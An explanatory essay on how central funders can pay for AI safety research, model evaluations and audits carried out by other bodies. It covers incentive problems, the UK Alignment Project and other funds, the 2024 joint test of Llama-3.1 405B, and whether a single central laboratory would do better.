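# Funding without operating: how a central body can pay for AI safety research and audits that others run

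## What does it mean to fund safety work without running it?

AI safety work covers research into how advanced AI models might cause harm, tests of what those models can do, and checks on whether the companies that build them take the precautions they promise. A central body, such as a ministry, an international organisation or a charitable foundation, can fund this work without doing it. It raises money and distributes it to implementing bodies, which carry out the work. These can be universities, private testing firms or AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks).

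Science funding has followed this pattern for decades. Congress set up the US National Science Foundation in 1950 to support research. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the foundation "shall not, itself, operate any laboratories or pilot plants". Congress directs it to spend its research money on work done by others, including organisations, individuals and agencies of foreign governments, if they are qualified by training and experience. Its stated aims also include strengthening the research staff of those outside organisations.

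### Four jobs

Every scheme of this kind involves raising money, choosing what to pay for, doing the work, and checking it. The central body raises the money, shares the choosing and checking with others, and does none of the work itself.

A fund shares the work of choosing projects with outsiders. It may announce that it wants better tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but the applicants decide what to propose, and outside scientists often rank the proposals. The National Science Foundation may also employ scientists on leave from academic, industrial and research institutions, so some of its staff come from the kinds of institutions it funds. The fund and the institute doing the research also share the work of checking results. The institute reviews its own results before it reports them, and the fund can then read the report, ask for the underlying records, or pay for a back-check,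 in which a second party repeats a measurement to find out whether the first examiner reported truthfully.

The work of an audit can itself be split between bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and compares who does each step in nine high-risk auditing regimes. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Stein and colleagues did not measure the quality of the audits. A fund that writes a test and pays an institute to run it has therefore handed over much less of the work than a fund that covers an institute's running costs and waits for the annual report.

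How much control a funder should give up is an old dilemma in research policy. Braun (2003) calls it a basic paradox that policy-makers want the research they fund to benefit society as much as possible without violating the independence of scientists. Independence matters for a further reason in AI testing, because others have little reason to believe an institute's findings if its funder tells it what to find.

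### What a funder can judge afterwards

Research, evaluations and audits differ in how easily a payer can tell good work from bad.

Research is the hardest to judge by its results. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes grants as upfront payments without goals that could be written into a contract, because neither the funder nor the researcher knows whether years of work will lead anywhere. If a team spends two years looking for a way to detect when a model conceals what it knows, and finds nothing, it may have worked hard on a problem that has no solution yet, or it may have done very little. A prize avoids this difficulty by paying only for success, but someone has to define success beforehand. The paper gives the example of the Wolfskehl Prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908 and awarded in 1997. Everyone knew roughly what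 a proof would be, whereas "make advanced AI safe" has no such clear test. A prize also doesn't pay anyone's salary in the meantime.

An evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, is easier to check. A second laboratory can put the same questions to the same model with the same settings and compare the answers. If the fund doubts a score, it can pay another laboratory to repeat the test.

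An audit is an independent examination of whether a developer meets a stated standard or keeps its own commitments. Audits are awkward because the developer has an interest in the outcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a serious audit needs deep access to non-public information, such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The developer controls that access. According to the paper, developers usually grant it through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A doubtful audit is therefore much harder to repeat than a doubtful evaluation, because the developer would have to grant access again. The developer may also have changed the system by then, and an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

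Audits also have limits, however careful the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. For now, anyone who pays for an audit is also relying to some extent on the audited company's honesty.

Stein and colleagues use the word "audit" for all of this, including exploratory evaluations. That may be convenient for someone who studies industries, but a funder has reason to distinguish audits from evaluations, since rerunning a suspicious evaluation is a decent remedy that often doesn't work for audits.

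### Money in, money out

A central body can receive assessed or voluntary contributions. An assessed contribution is a payment that the members of an organisation owe under an agreed scale, typically with richer countries paying more. Members sometimes break this obligation by failing to pay. A voluntary contribution is a payment that a donor may give, refuse or stop without breaking any obligation. Philanthropy, the money of private foundations and individuals, is also voluntary. Governments and private donors can earmark their money, which means restricting it to a named purpose or recipient, so even a fund with a large budget may have very little choice over how to spend it.

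A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to pay for its oversight, so individual companies don't decide whether to fund their examiners. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend using both public budgets and industry fees to fund safety institutes and outside auditors.

The simplest way for the fund to pay out money is a project grant, which pays for one stated piece of work. A core grant pays for an organisation's running costs and leaves it to set its own priorities. With a staged grant, the fund releases the money in parts and can stop if the results of a stage are disappointing. A conditional grant goes only to a government or body that accepts stated terms, such as sharing its test records. A matching grant covers a fixed share of what the recipient spends. At a rate of one half, an institute that spends $4 million on testing gets $2 million from the fund.

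None of these forms guarantees that more testing happens. An institute might already spend $3 million of its ministry's money on evaluations when it receives a $2 million grant. If its spending rises to $5 million, the whole grant has added to the work. If the ministry responds by withdrawing $2 million, the institute still spends $3 million, and the fund has in effect subsidised something else in the ministry's budget. The institute's receipts for the $2 million could look identical in both cases. Economists use the term additionality for the extent to which a grant increases total spending on a purpose instead of replacing the recipient's own money.

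### Three institutes and one model

Suppose a fund pays three national institutes the same amount to test the same AI model, and each sends back a score. The fund's staff were not present for the tests, so they cannot see how carefully each institute worked.

A fund that pays for safety work without running it faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the fund) depends on the choices of a better-informed party (the agent, here each institute). *Principals, agents and contracts* (Caswill, 2003) applies the idea to research councils and treats their awards as contracts that delegate resources. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) separates two versions of the problem, hidden action and hidden information.

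The typical hidden action is effort. One institute might spend weeks working out how to phrase its questions so that the model performs at its best, while another runs the test once with the default settings. The fund can't work out an institute's effort from the score alone, because the score also depends on the model, the software and luck. Arrow makes it a condition of the problem that the agent's action affects the outcome without completely determining it.

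Hidden information is something the agent has observed and the principal hasn't. An institute may know that it has no real expertise in cyberattacks, or that a test it says will take six months would take two. Arrow's example is the planned economy, where factories knew their capacity better than the planners did and had reason to understate it to get easier targets. Research funders have little outside help in spotting this. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that no clear market price forms where government is nearly the only buyer of basic research and universities are nearly the only sellers.

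Something very close to the example happened in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the tests. The institutes were partners in a network, not a fund's grantees, but their scores are a fair picture of what a fund would have received.

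On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US institute got 96.4% correct answers, the UK institute 94.8%, and Singapore at first 89.9%. A fund that saw only these scores might well have concluded that the Singapore team had been careless or that the other two had been too lenient. The three teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to two technical settings: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how long the model's reasoning could run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

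In the second test, on reading comprehension, the teams instead varied their prompts on purpose. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. It scored 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK, whose instructions were basic. (The score combines how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found.) The teams changed several things at once, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of effort, but it does suggest that preparation can change a result by several points.

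When a safety test looks for a dangerous ability, an examiner who makes little effort will tend to find less of it. That result is reassuring, so neither the institute nor the developer has an obvious reason to question it.

Paying several institutes helps, because a score that differs from the others gives the fund a reason to ask questions. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because institutes that all used the same default settings would agree even if those settings were wrong. The code and logs settled the mathematics discrepancy, and a fund could make their release a condition of the grant. But the number of conditions it could add is limited, since Arrow observes that detailed contracts are costly to write, understand and verify, which pushes people towards simple ones. The work is also getting more complicated, because testing AI agents, programs that plan and use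 tools on their own, involves many more settings to get wrong than a mathematics quiz. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) records that the network published tests of agents in July 2025, and that three members ran the cybersecurity part.

The fund's other lever is the next grant. Carnehl and colleagues set out a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which a funder pays again only if the recipient did the work every time before. Let v be what a grant is worth to an institute, κ the cost to the institute of doing the work properly, r the rate at which it discounts the future, and λ the chance, in each later period, that it has another project worth funding. An institute that shirks gets v once and nothing afterwards. An institute that works gets v − κ now and can expect (λ/r)(v − κ) from later grants. Working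 pays if

v − κ + (λ/r)(v − κ) ≥ v, which is the same as λ ≥ rκ/(v − κ).

If v is 10, r is 0.1 and careful work costs 5, honesty pays as long as the institute has at least a 10% chance of a further project in each period. If careful work costs 9, that chance must be at least 90%. The threat of losing future money is therefore weakest when thorough testing costs nearly as much as the grant is worth to the institute.

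The model also assumes better conditions for the fund than it would have in practice. In the model, the funder learns at the end of each period whether the recipient worked, which the fund in the example cannot see. Carnehl and colleagues call that assumption somewhat stringent and add that researchers can turn to other funders. A national institute with a budget from its own ministry can do without the fund, and a fund with only three qualified institutes will hesitate to drop one.

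Hidden information calls for a different remedy, applied when the funder chooses whom to fund. Carnehl and colleagues describe a result by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk for a funder that has one grant to give, learns the winner's true quality afterwards and can impose a limited penalty for lying. With enough applicants, the best procedure is to ask each whether it meets a threshold, shortlist all who say yes and some who say no, and pick the winner from the shortlist at random. Weaker applicants are given a chance because an institute that is certain to get nothing if it admits its weakness has an incentive to claim that it is strong.

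An AI safety fund is also an agent, acting for the governments or donors behind it, and they cannot easily see how carefully its staff choose projects or read reports. Caswill similarly describes public research funders as intermediaries between the state and researchers.

### Who can stop the money, who chooses the examiner, who controls the results

An audit involves the company being audited as well as the fund and the institutes, and that company may have more money than either. Whether the auditor can still report bad findings then depends a good deal on who holds three powers.

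An institute that depends on one donor's yearly gift has to worry more about displeasing that donor than an institute with several years of money in the bank does. This is true even if the donor never threatens to stop the money.

Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors whom the developer selects or pays from auditors who are independent of it, including those appointed by a public body. Under "auditee pays", the company both chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. The power to choose an auditor and the power to withhold payment can belong to different parties. For example, a levy takes the decision to pay away from the company but may leave it free to choose the auditor it prefers.

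Control of the results covers the right to publish, the timing of publication, and access to the logs that others would need to repeat the work. Even if a fund pays promptly and picks all three institutes itself, it gets little for its money if the developer decides which of their three scores others see.

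## Which AI safety funds already work this way?

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) launched a fund much like the one described above. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend and remain under human control. According to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, the institute also has more than 100 technical staff of its own. It therefore acts as a central body when it awards these grants and as an implementing body when it tests models.

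### Sixteen backers

The fund began with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first backers included two British research funders, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

In February 2026 British ministers announced that OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders had joined the fund, bringing its total to £27 million. OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money. The department gave no figure for Microsoft's contribution.

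The outside backers contribute voluntarily, and some give things other than cash. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits, which researchers can spend only on its cloud. Some private backers invest in companies working on alignment and take shares in return.

Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in the department's announcement that no organisation working alone would solve the hardest problems, and that independent teams were needed to test different assumptions. This is a reasonable argument for an AI developer to fund outside research rather than do it all itself. It also means that OpenAI is paying partly for the researchers' independence, so the terms of the grants matter.

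Those terms suggest that the Alignment Project is a shared application process for several funders rather than a single fund. The institute explained the terms to applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Only some funders accept applications from companies. The institute recommends four to six months for projects that it funds directly, but six to 24 months for the programme in general. The grant agreement is between the researcher's organisation and "the funder(s)" of that project. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may also score applications by its own criteria.

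A company that joins could therefore, in principle, support only the lines of research it likes, which would have much the same effect as earmarking.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants first filled in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. After checks on each organisation's legal status and finances, "research sponsors" assigned by the institute judged each proposal on five criteria, all of which it had to pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver.

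The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, or about one in eight. Its published timetable allowed one week between the deadline on 10 September 2025 and the first results. If the institute kept to it, reviewers assessed an average of more than 100 proposals a day.

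Each shortlisted team then worked with a research sponsor for about three or four weeks on its methods, risks and budget. To avoid "advocacy bias", the institute kept the sponsor off the panel that assessed the finished application. This was sensible, since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions.

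Sixty projects received grants, more than half of the shortlist but at most 7.5% of all applicants. The institute therefore rejected most applicants at the first stage, based on a few pages. It gave rejected applicants no individual feedback. The winners came from eight countries.

The fund also has a board of expert advisers, who guide its research focus. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of them, and one of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. This overlap illustrates a difficulty for any fund in a small field, where the people best qualified to advise it often lead the groups most likely to apply. It isn't evidence of favouritism, because under the published rules the selection board decides on grants and reviewers have to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards.

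### What the researchers do and how they get paid

LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. In a second project, economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what the system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The Stanford team is testing one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution.

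The institute monitors this work closely while it is under way. It pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones, and the reporting typically includes a monthly call with the research sponsor. If a team cannot finish and has no good reason, the funders may stop paying and ask for part of the money back.

This lets the institute judge effort much better than a fund that sees only a test score. A sponsor who does alignment research can probably tell after a few calls whether a team is really working on the problem. The disadvantage is that recipients must pay salaries before they are reimbursed, which is easy for Stanford but may be hard for a new non-profit with little cash. The institute allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

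The grants cover all eligible costs, so recipients do not have to provide matching funds. The grants do not pay for lobbying, staff training or equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends.

Researchers own the intellectual property they produce, and the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it. Their right to publish is less clear. In August 2025, applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, and one noted that several funders seemed to be involved. The institute said any restrictions would depend on the source of the money and the type of project, and that projects with venture capital might have to consider commercial or sensitive information. It advised applicants to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results.

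This may never matter for most of the 60 projects, because a result such as a theorem about training is unlikely to embarrass anyone. But it could matter if a team funded by an AI company finds that a safety method the company uses doesn't work. The published answer gives the team no general right to publish, so any protection depends on the team's own agreement. The institute told applicants that the terms of these agreements are typically not negotiable.

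### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government announced that a second round would open in the summer. In March the institute still expected this, according to a note on the fund's web page *Our priority research areas*. By August the institute had replaced that note with a notice that applications were closed, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, and that it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

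Part of the team had left by then. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the institute's alignment team were setting up a non-profit research organisation called Sequent. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the fund's backers.) Sequent is now called Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and two members of the alignment team, which the founders note had run the Alignment Project. More of the team's researchers were due to join them.

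The institute's note gives no reason for the second round falling through. The timing fits the departure of the people who ran the fund, but that doesn't show that their departure was the cause. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explains that he is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and will continue to advise the institute, but he doesn't mention the second round.

Money is another possible explanation. In February the institute described the £27 million as the total available for alignment research, but by August it reported on its website that "over £27 million" had been awarded in the first round. If the later statement is accurate, a second round would have needed new contributions.

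The institute's earlier grant programmes have also closed. *Grants* reports that it had selected 20 projects for the first, on the wider effects of AI on society and critical infrastructure. In March 2025 it opened the £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The fund's notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, gives 1 August 2025 as the closing date.

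The Challenge Fund tried to secure additionality by asking for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is hard to enforce because any applicant can claim to meet it.

Irregular rounds also weaken the fund's influence over its recipients. In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, only the prospect of later grants gives recipients a reason to work carefully, and a fund that never opens another round removes that prospect. Real researchers have other reasons to do good work, such as curiosity, professional pride and the opinion of other funders. Still, a fund without a predictable next round must rely more on monthly calls and milestone reports.

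### One very large grant

While the Alignment Project paused, its former staff raised far more money for a single organisation, Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, with $108 million given outright and $52 million that depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. At recent exchange rates, the total is more than four times what the Alignment Project's sixteen backers contributed for 60 projects.

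The grant was also confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks between the application deadline and a decision on much smaller sums. A single private donor doesn't have to run an open competition or agree with fifteen other backers.

Resolution will mostly do its own research, so it is an implementing body. It also has a small budget for regranting, which means passing some of its money on to alignment researchers elsewhere. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to add others. Its founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak out if they found alignment harder than expected. Being outside the companies leaves them well placed to do so, but they depend on one donor's continued support.

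### The companies' own fund

AI companies help finance the AI Safety Fund, but a separate organisation, Meridian Prime, administers it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the fund in *AI Safety Fund* as an initiative of more than $10 million. Those four companies pay into it alongside philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. Independent researchers carry out the funded work, and the fund's aims include standardised third-party evaluations as well as research.

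FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is one recipient of money from the AI Safety Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the fund among its main supporters in 2025, together with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. Having several funders gives a recipient some of the protection of a long-term grant, because it can risk displeasing one of them.

An independent administrator prevents a company from steering a particular grant, or at least makes it harder, but it cannot make the companies put more money into the fund. The Forum announced the first grants in April 2024. A call for proposals on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents closed in January 2025, and in May 2026 the Forum still listed it as the latest and was inviting researchers to register their interest in future rounds.

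The two funds also share many of their donors. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences support both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Applying to both helps a researcher if one fund's reviewers dislike an unusual idea. But if the AI companies had a bad year or lost interest in outside research, both funds could shrink at the same time.

### A proposed global fund

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, by far the largest sum under discussion. The fund is meant for developing countries, and Anews reported that it would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Guterres said the target was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company.

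That list does not include evaluations, audits or AI safety institutes. The fund could still help with them indirectly, because a country needs trained people and computing power before it can test an advanced model. But a government that spent its share on AI for schools and farms would be using the money as intended. In the same speech, Guterres presented the UN's work on safety separately, as a matter for its new scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance.

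The proposed fund is about eighty times the size of the Alignment Project. Even a small part of it would significantly increase funding for AI testing in poorer countries, if the fund's rules allowed spending on testing.

### Who pays the national institutes?

None of these funds gives a national AI safety institute regular money for evaluations. The Alignment Project supports universities, non-profit organisations and companies. The Canadian and Australian institutes contribute to that fund, which another national institute runs. The AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers, and the UN fund is still a proposal.

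The international network of AI safety institutes, whose members compared their tests of Llama-3.1 405B, attracted pledges of about $11 million from governments and foundations in 2024. The money was for research on the risks of AI-generated content, not for routine testing of new models.

The UK institute's new money comes mainly from its own government, which announced an additional £120 million for it on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money is meant for testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Neither report gives the institute's existing budget or the number of years the money covers, so the yearly increase could be very large or moderate. The total is more than four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project collected for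 outside researchers.

The same package includes £100 million for a new national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for the government's biosecurity work. According to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*, the credits are for the two companies' own models. They could save the government a lot of money, but it cannot use them to pay an outside laboratory or hire an examiner.

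## Why pay others instead of building one central laboratory?

British taxpayers provide most of the AI Security Institute's new money, but other countries benefit from its work too. If the institute discovers that a model can help someone plan a cyberattack, and the developer fixes the problem, people in Canada and Kenya are also safer.

A local government that considers only local benefits and costs will provide too little of anything that also helps its neighbours. Economists call the effect on neighbours a spillover, and it is a central subject of fiscal federalism, the theory of how levels of government should divide taxing and spending. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) traces this standard argument to a 1972 book by the economist Wallace Oates.

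### A test suite that no country will buy

Suppose a set of tests for dangerous biological knowledge costs £10 million to build. The tests are worth £6 million to the country that builds them and £3 million to each of four others, which can use the results for free. The five countries would gain £18 million in total, so the tests are worth building. But the first country would lose £4 million if it paid for them alone, so it doesn't build them.

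Any two of the other four could cover the missing £4 million and still gain more than they paid, which gives each a reason to wait for the others. Some economists have built models in which neighbours solve this problem through voluntary payments. In Wellisch's model, communities pay each other partly to prevent unwanted migration, but few people will emigrate because of a country's AI tests. Agrawal and colleagues, who describe the model in their review, regard such results as perhaps idiosyncratic exceptions.

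A central body can solve the problem by paying the same share of the cost as the share of benefits that fall abroad, which is two-thirds (£12 million of the £18 million). The first country then pays £3.33 million for £6 million in benefits, so it accepts. If the other four countries fund the central body equally, each pays £1.67 million and gets £3 million in benefits.

A grant of just over £4 million would also have persuaded the first country, but the two-thirds share has the advantage of leaving it a reason to turn down bad projects. It would build these tests at any cost up to £18 million, which is what they are worth to all five countries combined. If the central body paid 90%, the country would go ahead at any cost up to £60 million. This is why Oates wanted the rate of a matching grant to reflect the size of the spillover. *The New Federalism* (Oates, 1982) gives basic research as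 an example of work that deserves such a grant.

But the central body has to know what the tests are worth to each country, and the first country has a reason to understate its benefit. If it claims the tests are worth only £2 million at home, the foreign share rises to twelve-fourteenths and its bill falls from £3.33 million to £1.43 million.

Funding the central body is also politically difficult. A national government can tax all its provinces to pay for grants, but no world government can tax the four countries in the example. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Fiscal Federalism* notes that the traditional theory leaves out politics and political power. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, acknowledges that economists developed the theory for nation states and that it becomes more complicated even for the European Union. Each of the four countries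 would still prefer the other three to pay for the central body, so the fund has moved the free-riding problem from the tests to its own budget. That is some progress, because an agreed scale of assessed contributions at least shows who hasn't paid.

### Central money, but whose laboratory?

Tresch (2008) describes two ways to deal with a spillover. One is to move the decision up to a government whose territory includes everyone affected, and the other is to leave it where it is and adjust the incentives with grants. The example therefore supports central funding, but the central body could equally spend that money on its own laboratory.

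Some of the theory favours a central laboratory. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Besley and Coate in which central provision is better when spillovers are strong, and local provision is better when they are weak, because it suits local tastes. *Optimal fiscal federalism* reports the same pattern in three models. The pattern doesn't always hold, since *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) finds that larger spillovers can narrow the gap between central and local provision if local governments spend more. But where two-thirds of the benefits go to other countries, one central laboratory may well do better than national laboratories that get no outside help.

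Besley and Coate assume in their comparison that no matching grants correct the spillover. If a matching grant does correct it, central provision loses its main advantage, and the choice depends on who would do the work better.

Oates thinks local governments should provide most public services, because they know more about what residents need and a central government comes under political pressure to treat every place alike. This is convincing for buses and rubbish collection but less so for AI tests, because people in Paris and Singapore often use the same model. Local knowledge helps in testing whether the model gives dangerous advice in Malay or could help someone attack a particular power grid. It matters much less in testing whether the model can help design a nerve agent. A better reason to have several laboratories is that examiners make mistakes.

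### Three examiners and one flaw

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of three examiners has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all use the same method and any miss is due to that method, they miss the flaw together, and the chance stays at 30%. A fund that requires its three grantees to use one method may therefore pay for three examinations and be no more likely to find the flaw than if it had paid for one.

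Even partly shared errors are expensive. Imagine that a gap in a popular set of test questions hides the flaw from all three examiners with a probability of 0.1. Otherwise they err independently, with a probability of 0.222 each, so that each still misses the flaw 30% of the time overall. The probability that all three miss it is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11.

That is four times the figure for independent examiners, although only a third of each examiner's misses have a shared cause.

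These numbers are only illustrations. To get real ones, a fund could plant known flaws in test models and record which flaws each institute finds and which ones several institutes miss. Until someone does this, it is hard to know how much protection a second or third institute adds.

A fund nevertheless has a good reason to want one method, since scores from different tests are hard to compare. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds that researchers do not yet know how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Requiring every institute to use the same method is therefore risky, because that method may be wrong. The fund could instead require a short common test, which would expose technical mistakes like those in the joint test of Llama-3.1 405B, and let each institute design the rest of its examination.

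Separate organisations may still make the same mistakes, because three national institutes may hire from the same universities and download the same testing software. Conversely, a central laboratory could set up three teams and forbid them to compare notes, but the teams would still share a director, a budget and a relationship with the developer. A director anxious to keep the developer's cooperation could influence all three. A fund can also put pressure on its grantees, but an institute with other sources of money can resist more easily.

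Developers can also test each other's models using different methods. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic did this. Two companies that have built their own tests may well miss different problems, although as competitors they have a stake in the results.

Using more examiners also produces more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, the chance that at least one of three does so is 27%. A fund that pays for several opinions therefore needs a way to settle disagreements, such as a back-check, or it will soon start ignoring alarms.

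### The case for doing it all in one place

The calculation above assumes that each of the three laboratories is as good as a single central one, which may be false when skilled people are scarce. Suppose a well-staffed central laboratory has a 0.2 probability of missing a flaw, while three laboratories that divide the same staff each have a 0.6 probability of missing it. Even if their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.216. The single laboratory is slightly less likely to miss the flaw, and it needs only one building and one set of managers.

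*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares possible international bodies and raises the scarcity of AI safety talent as a serious concern, describing such talent as very scarce. A small institute may have only one person who understands a certain kind of test, and the work stops when that person leaves.

Computing power is scarce in most countries too. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. A country with a fraction of the remaining 5% cannot easily run large experiments alone. The article suggests that such countries pool their resources.

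Research groups can share computers without putting all their researchers in one building. *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (2025) describes a similar choice that European physicists faced. In its survey, nearly 75% of respondents supported large, distributed facilities for AI computing. The white paper also considers a single international facility, and the problems it lists include competition for the facility's resources, the difficulty of moving large datasets and the politics of managing it.

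Secrecy is a stronger argument for one laboratory. Some research requires access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. If each of three institutes has a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 6%. Adding institutes therefore raises the risk of theft, even though it also makes flaws in the model more likely to be found. Good protection is also expensive. Belfield (2024) reviewed AI companies' security in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and found that none met even the third of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A small institute is unlikely to do better.

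Whether researchers need a model's weights depends on the work. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop many evaluations by sending questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Research on how a model works internally does require weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model.

A central laboratory can also act quickly, because its staff are already on the payroll when a new model arrives. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an international body that would test leading models before release. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would submit their models for up to 30 days and pay for the body. The Alignment Project allowed more than 30 days to decide on grants, so a fund that started looking for an examiner when the model arrived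 would be too late. To meet such a deadline, it would have to pay institutes in advance to be ready.

Finally, one large laboratory may get better access than several small ones. A developer tired of negotiating with a dozen institutes might accept a single agreement, and a laboratory backed by many governments would be harder to refuse. Elliot Jones suggests in a chapter for Chatham House that such a body could obtain models from several companies and compare them in ways that no single company could.

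### Would a "CERN for AI" work?

Proposals for a central laboratory are often modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. Each member state has one vote on its council. Its founding treaty also gives it legal privileges and immunities, which, according to Jones, make it less exposed to political pressure than a national laboratory.

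Ho and colleagues call their version the AI Safety Project. It would have its own engineers, a lot of computing power and access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. Leading researchers would work there on making AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues also make the public-goods argument that AI safety may be underfunded by default, and that the Project would let many contributors pay for it together. Unlike CERN, it would not have to belong to governments.

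Ho and colleagues are cautious about whether the Project would work. It might draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can see how the newest systems are built and warn colleagues about problems. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both the Project and a company, which would reduce this loss but create a conflict of interest if the Project also judged their employers' models. The companies might also refuse to hand over valuable models. The paper leaves open whether the Project would be the most effective way to do the research.

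Jones adds that big scientific projects often run late and over budget. He also worries that AI companies could gain influence over a laboratory that depends on them for information, and that rivalry between the United States and China makes a new international institution harder to start now than after the Second World War. A laboratory that studies models in isolation would miss some of the harm that appears only when people use them. But he notes that a computing centre is easier to expand than a particle accelerator, because its owners can add chips and servers in stages.

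That last point also weakens the comparison with CERN. Three institutes can easily run separate tests on one model, but physicists could not do the same experiments if the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, were replaced by three smaller ones. A central AI safety laboratory may also need a company's permission to study its models, whereas CERN needs no such permission to study protons. Even CERN relies heavily on outsiders: over 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories contributed to the collider's design and construction.

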